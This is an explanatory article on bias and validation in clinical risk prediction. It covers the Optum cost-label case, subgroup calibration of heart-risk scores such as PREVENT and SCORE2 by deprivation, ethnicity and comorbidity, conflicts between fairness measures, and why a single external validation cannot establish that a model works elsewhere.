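### How equal illness led to unequal scores

The model's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

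Suppose Carol, who is white, and Denise, who is Black, each have five chronic conditions. Carol sees her specialists regularly, and her care cost $12,500 last year. Denise lives far from the clinic and often can't take time off work, so her care cost $10,000. The model correctly predicts that each woman's care will cost the same this year. If the programme enrols everyone with a predicted cost above $11,000, only Carol gets a nurse. At $2,000 per condition, Denise would need a sixth condition to qualify.

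In the real data, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific illnesses. Spending on Black patients was lower for specialists and planned hospital surgery but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two kinds of reason. Poverty makes it harder to get care, even with insurance, because of transport, work and childcare. Race may also matter directly, through discrimination or mistrust. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

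This is label bias, in which the recorded label differs systematically from the outcome that matters. Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent it, because Denise's past spending already reflected her poorer access to care. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), distorted labels did more harm when the other inputs strongly indicated a person's group. In two datasets where the inputs gave little indication of group, even the greatest distortion made no significant difference to the fairness measure.

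### What each check would have found

A faithful explanation of Denise's score would list her past spending, diagnoses and drugs. Her doctor would probably find this sensible, since all three are related to future need, and might be reassured that race was not on the list. Replacing the model with a readable equation would not help either if the equation also predicted cost.

Validating the score against cost would have been just as reassuring, even with separate results by race. In the top 5% of scores, later costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the median score, they were $5,147 and $4,995. If anything, the score slightly underestimated Black patients' costs. It would also have passed external validation at any hospital with the same pattern of spending.

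| Outcome checked | All patients together | Black and white patients separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost in the following year | Rises with the score | Nearly equal at equal scores |
| Chronic conditions | Rise with the score | 4.8 and 3.8 at the 97th percentile |

Only the comparison of chronic conditions by race reveals the fault. Analysts planning a stratified validation therefore have to choose the outcome as carefully as the groups. The same would apply to a test of calibration within deprivation groups if the recorded outcome depended on access to care.

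Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, turn this into a procedure for hospitals. An auditor first writes down the "ideal target", what the score should predict given the decision it informs, and then identifies the "actual target", what it does predict. Next, the auditor sorts patients into bands by score and plots each group's average ideal target in each band. Two people with the same score should have the same needs, although other definitions of fairness can conflict with this one. The playbook warns that no automated check can detect a wrong target, because a person has to say what the right one is.

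In the playbook's imagined audit, the head of the team using the score says it predicts "risk". The auditor learns only from the developer's promotional material that it predicts cost. Stating the label plainly would have been more useful here than any chart of the inputs.

### What a different label changes

Cost was a defensible choice because the programmes are partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost to judge the accuracy of ten widely used scores. But care management saves money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

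| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, at the price of finding fewer of the most expensive patients.

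The study's best-known result, given in its abstract, is that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures come from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual later health, which is not available when a model scores them. It also never gave a place to a sicker white patient below the threshold. The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by retraining its model.

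A count of chronic conditions isn't a perfect measure of need either. A patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so the count may miss more illness in people with poor access to care. The true gap could therefore be wider than 4.8 to 3.8. Hospitals also assume that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, but neither cost nor illness measures that benefit directly.

### The developer's response

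The study does not name the product, but Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, identifies the developer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. When the researchers contacted the company, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to use the results in a later version of the score.

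Optum publicly called the researchers' conclusions "misleading". It said they had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost". It also said the score was only one of many pieces of information, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. The first point is true, but it does not answer the researchers' objection that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

Doctors did little to correct the score, at least at this hospital. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled people at random from among those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. If it had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, the share would have been 26.9%.

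Government Technology reports that on 25 October 2019 New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth about the product, Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it.

### Later audits of cost-based scores

*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found that care-management models trained on a nationally representative US survey also had this bias, and that simple corrections reduced it significantly. Milliman, which develops its own risk scores, tested two of its models on Medicare patients and reported no sign of racial bias. How reassuring that result is depends on which outcome Milliman tested against, because Optum's score would have passed a test against cost.

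Developers who have only cost data can still reduce the harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with the 128 that remained after they removed past spending and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

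More information made the selection worse because some of it concerned only the label. Suppose that, with the other inputs held fixed, an extra input is associated with higher cost but with less illness or no difference in illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that a model linear in that input then predicts illness better without it. An explanation could help by showing developers how heavily a model relies on past spending. But if they removed that input and validated the model against cost, the results would favor putting it back, just as ordinary validation would have favored reversing the edits to the asthma term.

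Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, offer a way to compare possible labels before building the final model. Their method, AEquity, uses a small sample to estimate how many patients a model would need to learn the patterns in each group. In the care-management data, 1,024 patients were enough to show a problem with using cost as the label. Among patients at high risk by total cost, the estimates for Black and white patients differed by a factor of about 1.4, but they did not differ significantly when chronic conditions were the label. But the method can only compare labels that someone has already recorded, and how hard a group's patterns are to learn is only indirect evidence of what its members need.

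Cost can be a reasonable label for other purposes. Stanford HAI describes how Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, predicts spending from demographics and diagnoses to set payments to private plans, which account for more than $450 billion a year. The payments are supposed to cover the plans' expenses, so cost is much closer to the ideal target than it is in care management. But if past spending on a group was too low for its needs, payments based on that spending will be too low for plans to treat the group properly.

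### When the label is a diagnosis

Many clinical risk models predict a recorded diagnosis, which depends on access to care as well as on illness. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that uses a person's age, race and body mass index to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed them with diabetes. The model underestimated risk in every group when judged against a label that also counted blood tests. The underestimate was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though the model included race as an input.

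Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, measured how much such labels miss. They studied 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that tested everyone's blood at enrolment whether or not a doctor saw a need. Of those with blood sugar in the diabetes range, 19% had no record of diabetes. The figure was 32% for poor kidney function and 62% for anaemia. One abnormal result is not enough for a diagnosis, so some of these people may not have needed a diagnosis.

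Jeong and colleagues then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis to test. Gradient-boosted models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with abnormal results than models trained on the blood tests. Validating against later diagnoses could also lead to choosing the wrong model. The researchers compared several gradient-boosted models for anaemia, each trained on a different label. The model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst, by AUROC, at identifying people whose enrolment blood test showed anaemia.

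Records do not always miss more illness in disadvantaged groups, so an analyst cannot correct for label bias by assuming that they do. Among people whose anaemia was initially unrecorded, doctors recorded it within five years 11 percentage points more often in the most deprived fifth than in the least deprived, and 14 points more often in non-white than in white participants. Severity did not explain the differences.

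Few hospitals can test everyone, but they can test some of the people whose records lack results. The playbook describes an organisation that wanted to find patients with poorly controlled diabetes. It trained its model only on people who had had a blood test, because counting everyone else as healthy would have hidden cases among people who rarely saw a doctor. It then planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest predicted risk. The results would also help check whether the model works for untested people, who may differ from those it was trained on.

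## Heart-risk scores tested by deprivation and comorbidity

Heart-risk scores predict heart attacks and strokes directly, so they largely avoid the care-management score's problem of predicting a proxy. They are also short equations with familiar inputs, but they can underestimate risk for poorer patients.

### Four readable equations

Doctors use these scores to decide which healthy people should take drugs to lower cholesterol or blood pressure. Each score estimates the chance of a first cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, within ten years. All use age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, but they differ in how they handle ethnicity and deprivation.

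| Score | Region | Race or ethnicity | Deprivation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled Cohort Equations (2013) | United States | Separate equations for Black and White people | Not used |
| PREVENT (2023) | United States | Not used | Optional, by zip code |
| QRISK3 (2017) | United Kingdom | Used | Used, by postcode |
| SCORE2 (2021) | Europe | Not used | Not used |

The Pooled Cohort Equations use the White equation for everyone who is neither Black nor White. According to *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations*, this overestimates risk for some groups, including Asian and Hispanic people. The equations for Black people came from a small sample of 2,641 women and 1,647 men.

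The replacement, PREVENT, was developed from a much larger sample than its predecessor. *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Khan, Matsushita and colleagues, 2024) used data from 3.28 million people in 25 datasets. *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease* (Khan, Coresh and colleagues, 2023), an American Heart Association statement, explains the design. The developers considered machine learning but chose regression because it does as well with established risk factors and shows how strongly each one is linked to risk.

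The developers decided to leave out race before they built the model. They regard race as a social category that stands in for many different experiences, and they feared that including it would encourage doctors to see it as a biological cause and treat people differently because of it. But Black Americans do have more cardiovascular disease, so the developers wanted to measure the social conditions behind the difference. Few datasets recorded these conditions well, so they settled on the social deprivation index, which describes the area where a person lives. They made it optional because only some of the datasets included it.

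Khan and colleagues warned that PREVENT might underestimate risk in disadvantaged groups, who are already less likely to get the drugs they need. In studies of PREVENT, the calibration slope usually describes how observed risk rises with predicted risk, so a slope well above 1 means that the score underestimates risk. In their own check, the slope among Black people was a reassuring 1.11.

### Testing a fixed score in each group

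A stratified validation of a score like this has four steps:

1. **Freeze the model.** Analysts apply the published equation unchanged. If they refit it first, they are testing a different model.
2. **Choose the groups and the outcome in advance.** An analyst who looks at 20 groups in which the score is perfectly calibrated should expect one of them to look miscalibrated by chance.
3. **Report calibration, AUROC and net benefit for each group**, with intervals.
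4. **Decide what to do.** The options are to use the score as it is, recalibrate it for some groups, or restrict its use to the groups in which it works.

In an invented example, a score gives half of people a ten-year risk of 2%, a quarter 6% and a quarter 10%, both in a less deprived group of 16,000 and in a more deprived group of 4,000. It therefore predicts 800 events in the first group and 200 in the second, but 720 and 280 occur. Within each group, the predictions are wrong by the same proportion at every level of risk.

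| Group | Expected | Observed | O/E ratio (95% interval) | AUROC | Net benefit at 7.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less deprived | 800 | 720 | 0.90 (0.84 to 0.97) | 0.68 | 0.004 |
| More deprived | 200 | 280 | 1.40 (1.25 to 1.57) | 0.69 | 0.018 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.06) | 0.68 | 0.007 |

The overall O/E ratio is perfect because the two errors cancel out. The AUROC doesn't reveal them either, since it is almost the same in both groups.

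The errors matter because doctors apply one threshold to everyone. A 2025 US guideline, for example, recommends drugs for mildly raised blood pressure if PREVENT predicts a risk of 7.5% or more. In the invented example, a more deprived person needs an actual risk of 10.5% to reach that threshold, and a less deprived person needs only 6.75%. The 1,000 more deprived people with a predicted risk of 6% have an actual risk of 8.4%, so they should get treatment but do not.

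Net benefit is higher in the more deprived group, although the score is less accurate there, because more people in that group have events. Net benefit is useful for comparing two policies within the same group, but not for comparing groups.

Recalibrating the score for everyone would change nothing, because the overall ratio is already 1. Suppose the analysts instead multiply the predictions for the more deprived group by 1.4. The 1,000 people at 6% move to 8.4% and qualify for treatment, and 84 of them would have had an event. The group's net benefit rises from 0.018 to 0.020. The analysts would still have to test the corrected score on new patients, and doctors would need to know each patient's deprivation level to use it.

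### Income and ethnicity in The Hague

In *SCORE2 cardiovascular risk prediction models in an ethnic and socioeconomic diverse population*, Kist, Vos and colleagues (2023) tested SCORE2 by following 155,000 people aged 40 to 70 around The Hague who had no previous cardiovascular disease or diabetes. SCORE2 has four versions, for countries with low, moderate, high and very high risk, and the Netherlands uses the low-risk one. That version predicted 5,495 cardiovascular events, and 6,966 occurred.

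Poorer people have more heart disease partly because more of them smoke or have high blood pressure. SCORE2 already includes those inputs, so the test result could have been the same at every income level. The test shows how much of the extra risk those inputs don't account for. The C-statistic in the table is a version of the AUROC that adjusts for people being followed for different lengths of time.

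| Group, by household income | Events | O/E ratio | Approximate 95% interval | C-statistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men, lowest fifth | 653 | 1.54 | 1.43 to 1.66 | 0.70 |
| Men, highest fifth | 1,196 | 1.17 | 1.11 to 1.24 | 0.72 |
| Women, lowest fifth | 555 | 1.64 | 1.51 to 1.78 | 0.73 |
| Women, highest fifth | 555 | 0.94 | 0.86 to 1.02 | 0.71 |

The score ranked people about equally well at every income level, but it underestimated risk much more for the poorest. The intervals in the table are calculated from the numbers of events. The published intervals (1.52 to 1.57 for the poorest men, for example) are too narrow for those numbers, so they probably leave out most of the effect of chance.

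SCORE2's moderate-risk version had an overall observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 1.02 in both men and women, so a Dutch analyst who looked only at the total would have recommended switching to it. If it raises everyone's predicted risk by about the same proportion, its ratios would be roughly 1.2 for the poorest men and 0.9 for the richest, and 1.4 and 0.8 for women. It would then still underestimate risk for the poorest people and overestimate it for the richest.

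The largest errors were among people from Suriname, most of whom had South Asian ancestry. Their O/E ratio was 1.92 for men and 1.86 for women, and it reached 2.53 for men in the lowest income fifth. That last figure is much less certain because only 300 Surinamese men had events, an average of 60 per income fifth, while Kist and colleagues had set a minimum of 200 per group. With 60 events, the confidence interval would run from about 2.0 to 3.3.

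Missing data may also have affected the results. Half the records did not give smoking status, and the researchers counted those people as non-smokers. If many of them did smoke, the score would have underestimated their risk for that reason alone. But a third of the cohort were recorded as smokers, compared with 15% of the people used to build SCORE2, so the records cannot have missed smoking on a huge scale.

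Kist and colleagues suggest scoring higher-risk groups with the versions of SCORE2 meant for higher-risk countries. In their cohort, this would have raised the share who qualify for treatment from 10% to 17% among men and from 2% to 5% among women. Doctors rarely know a patient's income, but the researchers think eligibility for housing or healthcare benefits could be used instead.

QRISK3, by contrast, includes deprivation in its equation. It uses the Townsend score, which combines unemployment, car ownership, home ownership and overcrowding in the person's area. Readers can see from the equation that it adjusts for deprivation, but they cannot tell whether the adjustment is adequate.

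### PREVENT without race

The developers of PREVENT hoped that the deprivation index would account for some of the risk for which race had been a proxy. Gauen, Petito and colleagues tested this in *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults* (2026) on 161,202 people in their thirties who belonged to a Californian health system. They reported predicted risk divided by observed risk. The table shows the inverse, the usual observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio.

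| Group | People | Events | C-statistic | O/E ratio (95% interval) | O/E ratio with deprivation index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 14,333 | 203 | 0.72 | 1.85 (1.54 to 2.08) | 1.82 |
| White | 43,385 | 328 | 0.68 | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.52) | 1.09 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 20,137 | 143 | 0.72 | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.69) | 1.06 |
| Hispanic | 83,347 | 512 | 0.70 | 0.93 (0.86 to 1.56) | 0.91 |

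Black members had nearly twice as many events as PREVENT predicted, and adding the deprivation index made almost no difference. One reason may be that the index is a neighbourhood average and did not capture what raised Black members' risk. About 13% of both Black and Hispanic members lived in the most deprived tenth of areas, but the score did not underestimate risk for Hispanic members.

About 1.4% of Black members had an event within ten years, whereas PREVENT predicted about 0.8%. Both figures are far below 7.5%, so correcting the score would change few treatment decisions at this age, despite the large proportional error. The same proportional error would affect many more decisions for people in their fifties.

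Older populations show a similar pattern. Harris, Bilker and Hennessy (2026), in *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations*, describe a test of the equations in 2.5 million US veterans. The slope was 1.09 overall and 1.29 for Black veterans, and recalibration only partly closed the gap.

In *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice*, Hong, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested PREVENT on 406,230 patients of Duke University's health system. The C-statistic was 0.75 for men and 0.77 for women. But Harris and colleagues point out that the score clearly underestimated risk for Black patients, for people in the most deprived neighbourhoods, and for those with no insurance or with Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Fitting new models to Duke's data improved calibration only modestly.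 In advice quoted by the news site AJMC (2026), the researchers say health systems should perform "subgroup-specific calibration checks" before they use the score, particularly if they use a risk threshold to decide who gets treatment.

Two studies report favorable results for PREVENT. In *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call it a "reliable, fair tool for diverse populations" and report that recalibrating it or adding social predictors brought minimal benefit. Several of them also worked on the Duke study. In *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) tested it on 361,778 primary care patients and found that it performed well and did better than the Pooled Cohort Equations in each racial and ethnic group.

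Results also vary by health system. The American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025) describes a test on 270,320 patients in four US health systems. PREVENT underestimated risk in three of them and was close to the observed rate in the fourth. The underestimate was worse for women in two systems and for men in another. A health system therefore cannot assume that a correction for one group from a study done elsewhere will work for its own patients.

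A broad category can hide differences between the groups within it, just as an overall average can. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* reports that the equations were well calibrated overall in 542,848 adults, but that their performance varied among Asian ethnic groups.

### Patients with other illnesses

Heart-risk scores tested by comorbidity have both overestimated and underestimated risk. Khan and colleagues cite a study that pooled eight cohorts with 37,311 people, in which the Pooled Cohort Equations had a C-statistic of 0.76 but overestimated risk. Calibration was worst in people with moderate or severe obesity, for whom the ratio of observed to expected events was about 0.74.

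For people with HIV, by contrast, heart-risk scores probably underestimate risk. Earlier research found that the Pooled Cohort Equations do so, and *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* reports that PREVENT gives even lower predictions. If doctors switched to PREVENT and kept the same thresholds, many fewer people with HIV would get a strong recommendation to take statins. But the study had no data on later heart attacks or strokes, so it could not test which score was more accurate.

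In the four US health systems, PREVENT ranked patients less well if they had diabetes or took blood pressure drugs. Its predictions for these patients were not necessarily less accurate, because the AUROC falls whenever a group contains a narrow range of risks, as it probably did for the 4C score in patients over 70. In the invented example, leaving out everyone with a predicted risk of 2% would lower the AUROC for the less deprived group from 0.68 to 0.57 without changing any prediction. The same effect probably partly explains why PREVENT's C-statistics were 0.68 to 0.72 among Californians in their thirties, while its developers found 0.76 to 0.81 in adults aged 30 to 79.

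Similar AUROCs in two groups can be just as misleading. In *Clinical Context Is More Important Than Data Quantity*, Sim, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system that warns of deterioration in hospital patients, using 24,359 admissions in South Korea. The AUROC was 0.86 for patients with many other illnesses and 0.85 for the rest, and the researchers called the system's performance robust in both groups. But 4.8% of the first group deteriorated, and only 1.0% of the second. If the system had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75% in both groups, 14% of its alarms would be correct for the sicker patients and 3% for the rest. The study did not report calibration.

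Deaths from other causes also complicate validation, because patients with several illnesses often die before they can have a heart attack. If 200 of 1,000 such patients die of cancer in the first month and 80 of the remaining 800 later have a heart attack, the true risk is 8%. The Kaplan–Meier method, a common way to estimate observed risk, treats the 200 as if they had dropped out of the study and gives 80/800, or 10%. A score that correctly predicted 8% would then appear to have an O/E ratio of 1.25.

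Harris and colleagues note that the Duke study used Kaplan–Meier estimates, so it may have exaggerated how much PREVENT underestimates risk in groups with high mortality. The choice of estimates cannot be the whole explanation, because the study of veterans accounted for deaths from other causes and still found a gap for Black veterans.

Harris and colleagues also propose a cause within PREVENT itself. The model treats all non-cardiovascular deaths as one category, and the mix of causes in its development data may not match that of veterans or poorer patients, more of whom die from overdose, suicide or injury. The researchers expect this mismatch to make PREVENT underestimate cardiovascular risk in those groups. The error could run the other way, because extra overdose deaths leave fewer people alive to have a heart attack, which on its own would make the predictions too high. Harris and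 colleagues accept that the idea still needs direct testing.

### Small groups and missing records

An analyst's ability to detect an error depends mainly on the number of events in the group. With O observed events, the 95% interval for the O/E ratio runs approximately from the ratio divided by e^(1.96/√O) to the ratio multiplied by the same factor. For the more deprived group in the invented example, O is 280 and the interval is 1.25 to 1.57. In a cohort a tenth of the size, with 28 events against 20 expected, the ratio would still be 1.4 but the interval would be 0.97 to 2.03. That interval includes both perfect calibration and twice as many events as predicted, so the smaller study would not show that the score is well calibrated for this group.

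| Events in the group | Approximate margin of error for the O/E ratio |
| --- | --- |
| 28 | 45% |
| 100 | 22% |
| 200 | 15% |
| 420 | 10% |

If 5% of people have an event, a group needs about 4,000 people to produce 200 events. A group of people in their thirties, with a risk of 0.7%, needs nearly 29,000. Combining five levels of deprivation with three of comorbidity makes 15 groups, which together need at least 3,000 events.

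Some of the most informative cohorts are far too small to give precise estimates. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* followed 1,998 Black and White adults and had individual data on poverty, education, employment and home ownership. Unemployed people were about 3.4 times as likely to die of cardiovascular disease as others with the same PREVENT score. But only about 55 people died of it within ten years, so the interval around the 3.4 estimate is wide, from 1.8 to 6.4.

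Larger studies usually depend on health records, which are often incomplete. Gauen and colleagues started with more than a million members aged 20 to 39 without cardiovascular disease and excluded three quarters of them, mostly because a test result was missing or outside the range PREVENT accepts. At Duke, only 127,151 of the 406,230 patients had complete records. For the others, Hong and colleagues replaced the missing values with the median for people of the same race and sex. PREVENT underestimated risk more in the full cohort than among patients with complete records.

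*The coverage gap in PREVENT* argues that such methods cannot solve the problem, because the chance that a test is missing is related to the patient's risk. This relationship can differ between settings. In the Korean hospital, a missing blood test often meant that the doctor had no concerns, so it was reasonable to assume a normal result. Outside hospital, it may mean that the patient rarely sees a doctor, which makes that assumption much less safe.

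Data on deprivation can be missing too. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 more deprived people in the invented example have no recorded address, perhaps because they are homeless, and 56 of them have an event. If the analysts leave them out, 224 events remain against 180 expected, and the O/E ratio falls from 1.40 to 1.24. The score would look better because the test excluded the people whose risk it underestimated most. Analysts can guard against this by reporting people with unknown deprivation as a separate group.

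### Fairness measures that cannot all hold

Gauen and colleagues judged PREVENT's discrimination to be fair, because the C-statistics of the four ethnic groups differed by at most 0.04. But they judged its calibration to be biased, because the prediction errors for Black members differed significantly from those for every other group.

Sensitivity, a third measure, was highest among Black members at all three treatment thresholds the researchers tried, which alone would have suggested that the score favoured them. More Black members had high predicted risks, even though those predictions were still too low.

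Some of these conflicts would remain even if the score were perfectly calibrated. Suppose the analysts in the invented example correct the predictions for both groups, and doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is 7.5% or above.

| After recalibration | Less deprived | More deprived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who have an event | 4.5% | 7% |
| Treated, among people who would have an event (sensitivity) | 50% | 80% |
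| Treated, among people who would not (false positive rate) | 24% | 48% |
| Would have an event, among people treated (precision) | 9% | 11% |

The predictions are now right in both groups, and the same threshold applies to everyone. But either group could still call the result unfair. The score misses half of the events in the less deprived group and only a fifth in the more deprived group, and more deprived people are twice as likely to get treatment they do not need.

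No adjustment can remove all the differences, because the measures are linked by arithmetic:

false positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − precision)/precision × r/(1 − r)

Here r is the share of the group who have an event. If r differs between two groups but the score has the same sensitivity and precision in both, its false positive rates must differ, unless it produces no false positives.

Doctors could equalise sensitivity by also treating the less deprived people whose corrected risk is 5.4%. Sensitivity would then be 80% in both groups, and the false positive rates would be almost equal at 49% and 48%. But precision in the less deprived group would fall to 7%, and 4,000 people would take tablets even though their risk was below the level at which doctors think the benefits outweigh the harms.

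For a decision like this, good calibration in every group seems the most important requirement, because without it a 7.5% risk does not mean the same thing for everyone. The case for equal sensitivity is stronger when a programme has a fixed number of places and people disagree about who should get them, a question statistics cannot settle.

Measures that compare rankings between groups do not solve the problem either. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* applies one of them, the cross-group AUC, to PREVENT. The cross-group AUC is the probability that someone in one group who has an event gets a higher score than someone in the other group who does not. In the invented example, the original predictions give a cross-group AUC of 0.68 in one direction and 0.69 in the other, so it would not have revealed the miscalibration.

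### What the reporting guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist of 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. They should describe known health inequalities between social groups, justify the study's size and explain how they handled missing data. They should also report the model's performance with confidence intervals, including for key groups of patients, and any recalibration for particular groups.

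PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for people who assess studies of prediction models, such as systematic reviewers. For a study that tests an existing model, it has 18 questions about the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Reviewers use the answers to judge whether the results are likely to be biased and whether they apply to the patients of interest.

Neither document sets a minimum level of performance or lists the groups every study must examine. A researcher can follow TRIPOD+AI and report results by sex and age but not by deprivation or comorbidity. Following a checklist also doesn't guarantee correct statistics. Kist and colleagues followed the original TRIPOD checklist but published an interval of 1.30 to 1.30 for the O/E ratio in men. With 4,251 events, the interval should extend about 3% either side of the estimate.

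## What external validation cannot show

PREVENT's accuracy varied between four US health systems, so a team that tested it in only one could have called it a success or a failure, depending on which one. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that such variation is normal and that nobody should call a model "externally valid", because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

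### A result from one place and time

Researchers tested a COVID-19 mortality model in 24 cohorts from 16 countries, and its performance varied widely between them. Its average AUROC was 0.77, and its average ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) was 0.65, so it usually overestimated risk. The 95% prediction interval, where a new cohort's result should fall 19 times out of 20, was 0.63 to 0.87 for the AUROC and 0.23 to 1.89 for the O/E ratio. If the model gives a group of patients an average risk of 20%, the true rate at the next hospital could therefore be anywhere from about 5% to 38%. A single external validation gives one result from that range but doesn't show how wide the range is.

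Part of this variation is harmless, since the AUROC also falls when patients are more alike. For 104 cardiovascular models, the median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the external median to 0.68, so those differences explained about a third of the fall.

Measurements vary too, as the two kinds of LDH kit showed for the COVID-19 tree. They can vary as much between clinicians as between kits. When 40 clinicians examined women with ovarian tumours, the share of patients each recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20%, partly because they disagreed about what counted. Measuring more carefully can even make predictions worse, because the model's weights were fitted to less careful measurements.

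Differences in clinical routine can also inflate a model's measured performance. A neural network for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78 on a random test set. This fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms. It fell to 0.52 when they also matched the images on details such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order, so almost none of the network's success came from detecting the fracture itself.

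Changes over time, or drift, can make a model that once worked inaccurate. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, and researchers compared its predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) fell from 0.73 to 0.37. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have seen no problem.

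Readable models drift as well. Researchers built several models to predict kidney injury on 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals, using methods from logistic regression to neural networks. By 2012 all of them overestimated risk more than they had at first, although their AUROCs had barely changed.

Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results from tens of varied hospitals would be reassuring but would not guarantee that a model will work at the next one. They want each hospital to test a model locally before using it, then monitor it and update it when necessary. They are sceptical of journals requiring every paper on a new model to include an external validation, because developers can then report the one setting where the model did well.

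The title sets a higher standard of certainty than doctors expect of any medical tool. The paper's practical advice is sounder: researchers should report how much a model's performance varies between places, and stop treating validation as a test that a model passes once.

### Convenient data and secret formulas

*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers tend to test a model on whatever outside dataset is available, and that its patients may not resemble those the model is meant for. The test of 104 cardiovascular models, for example, used data from clinical trials. If a trial excludes people with kidney failure, it cannot show how well a model works for them, however many other people it enrols.

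Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. Van Calster and colleagues ask developers to make the model available so that others can test it. If a supplier keeps the formula secret, usually only its customers can run the model, and only on their own patients. The Michigan test of Epic's first sepsis model appeared about four years after release, when the model was already in wide use.

### Schizophrenia models outside their own trials

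A model can fail outside the setting where it was trained even when the data are unusually clean. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. The trials used the same symptom scale and similar procedures, and 1,513 patients had results after four weeks. The researchers trained a penalised regression on 217 inputs, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict whether a patient's main symptoms would be mild or absent by week four.

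They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 0.5.

| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Results better than chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same patients who trained the model | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from another trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
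| Patients from the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Pooling four trials gave the model a larger and more varied set of patients, but the average stayed at 0.54. The worst result rose from 0.48 to 0.50, and a larger share of the tests beat chance.

Chekroud and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The patients may have differed too much, since one trial enrolled teenagers, another enrolled older adults and a third enrolled people in their first episode. The trials may not have recorded what matters, such as patients' social circumstances. Or the outcome may depend on features of the trial itself, such as how it recruited people. A model trained on one trial cannot learn the effects of these features, because they were the same for everyone in it.

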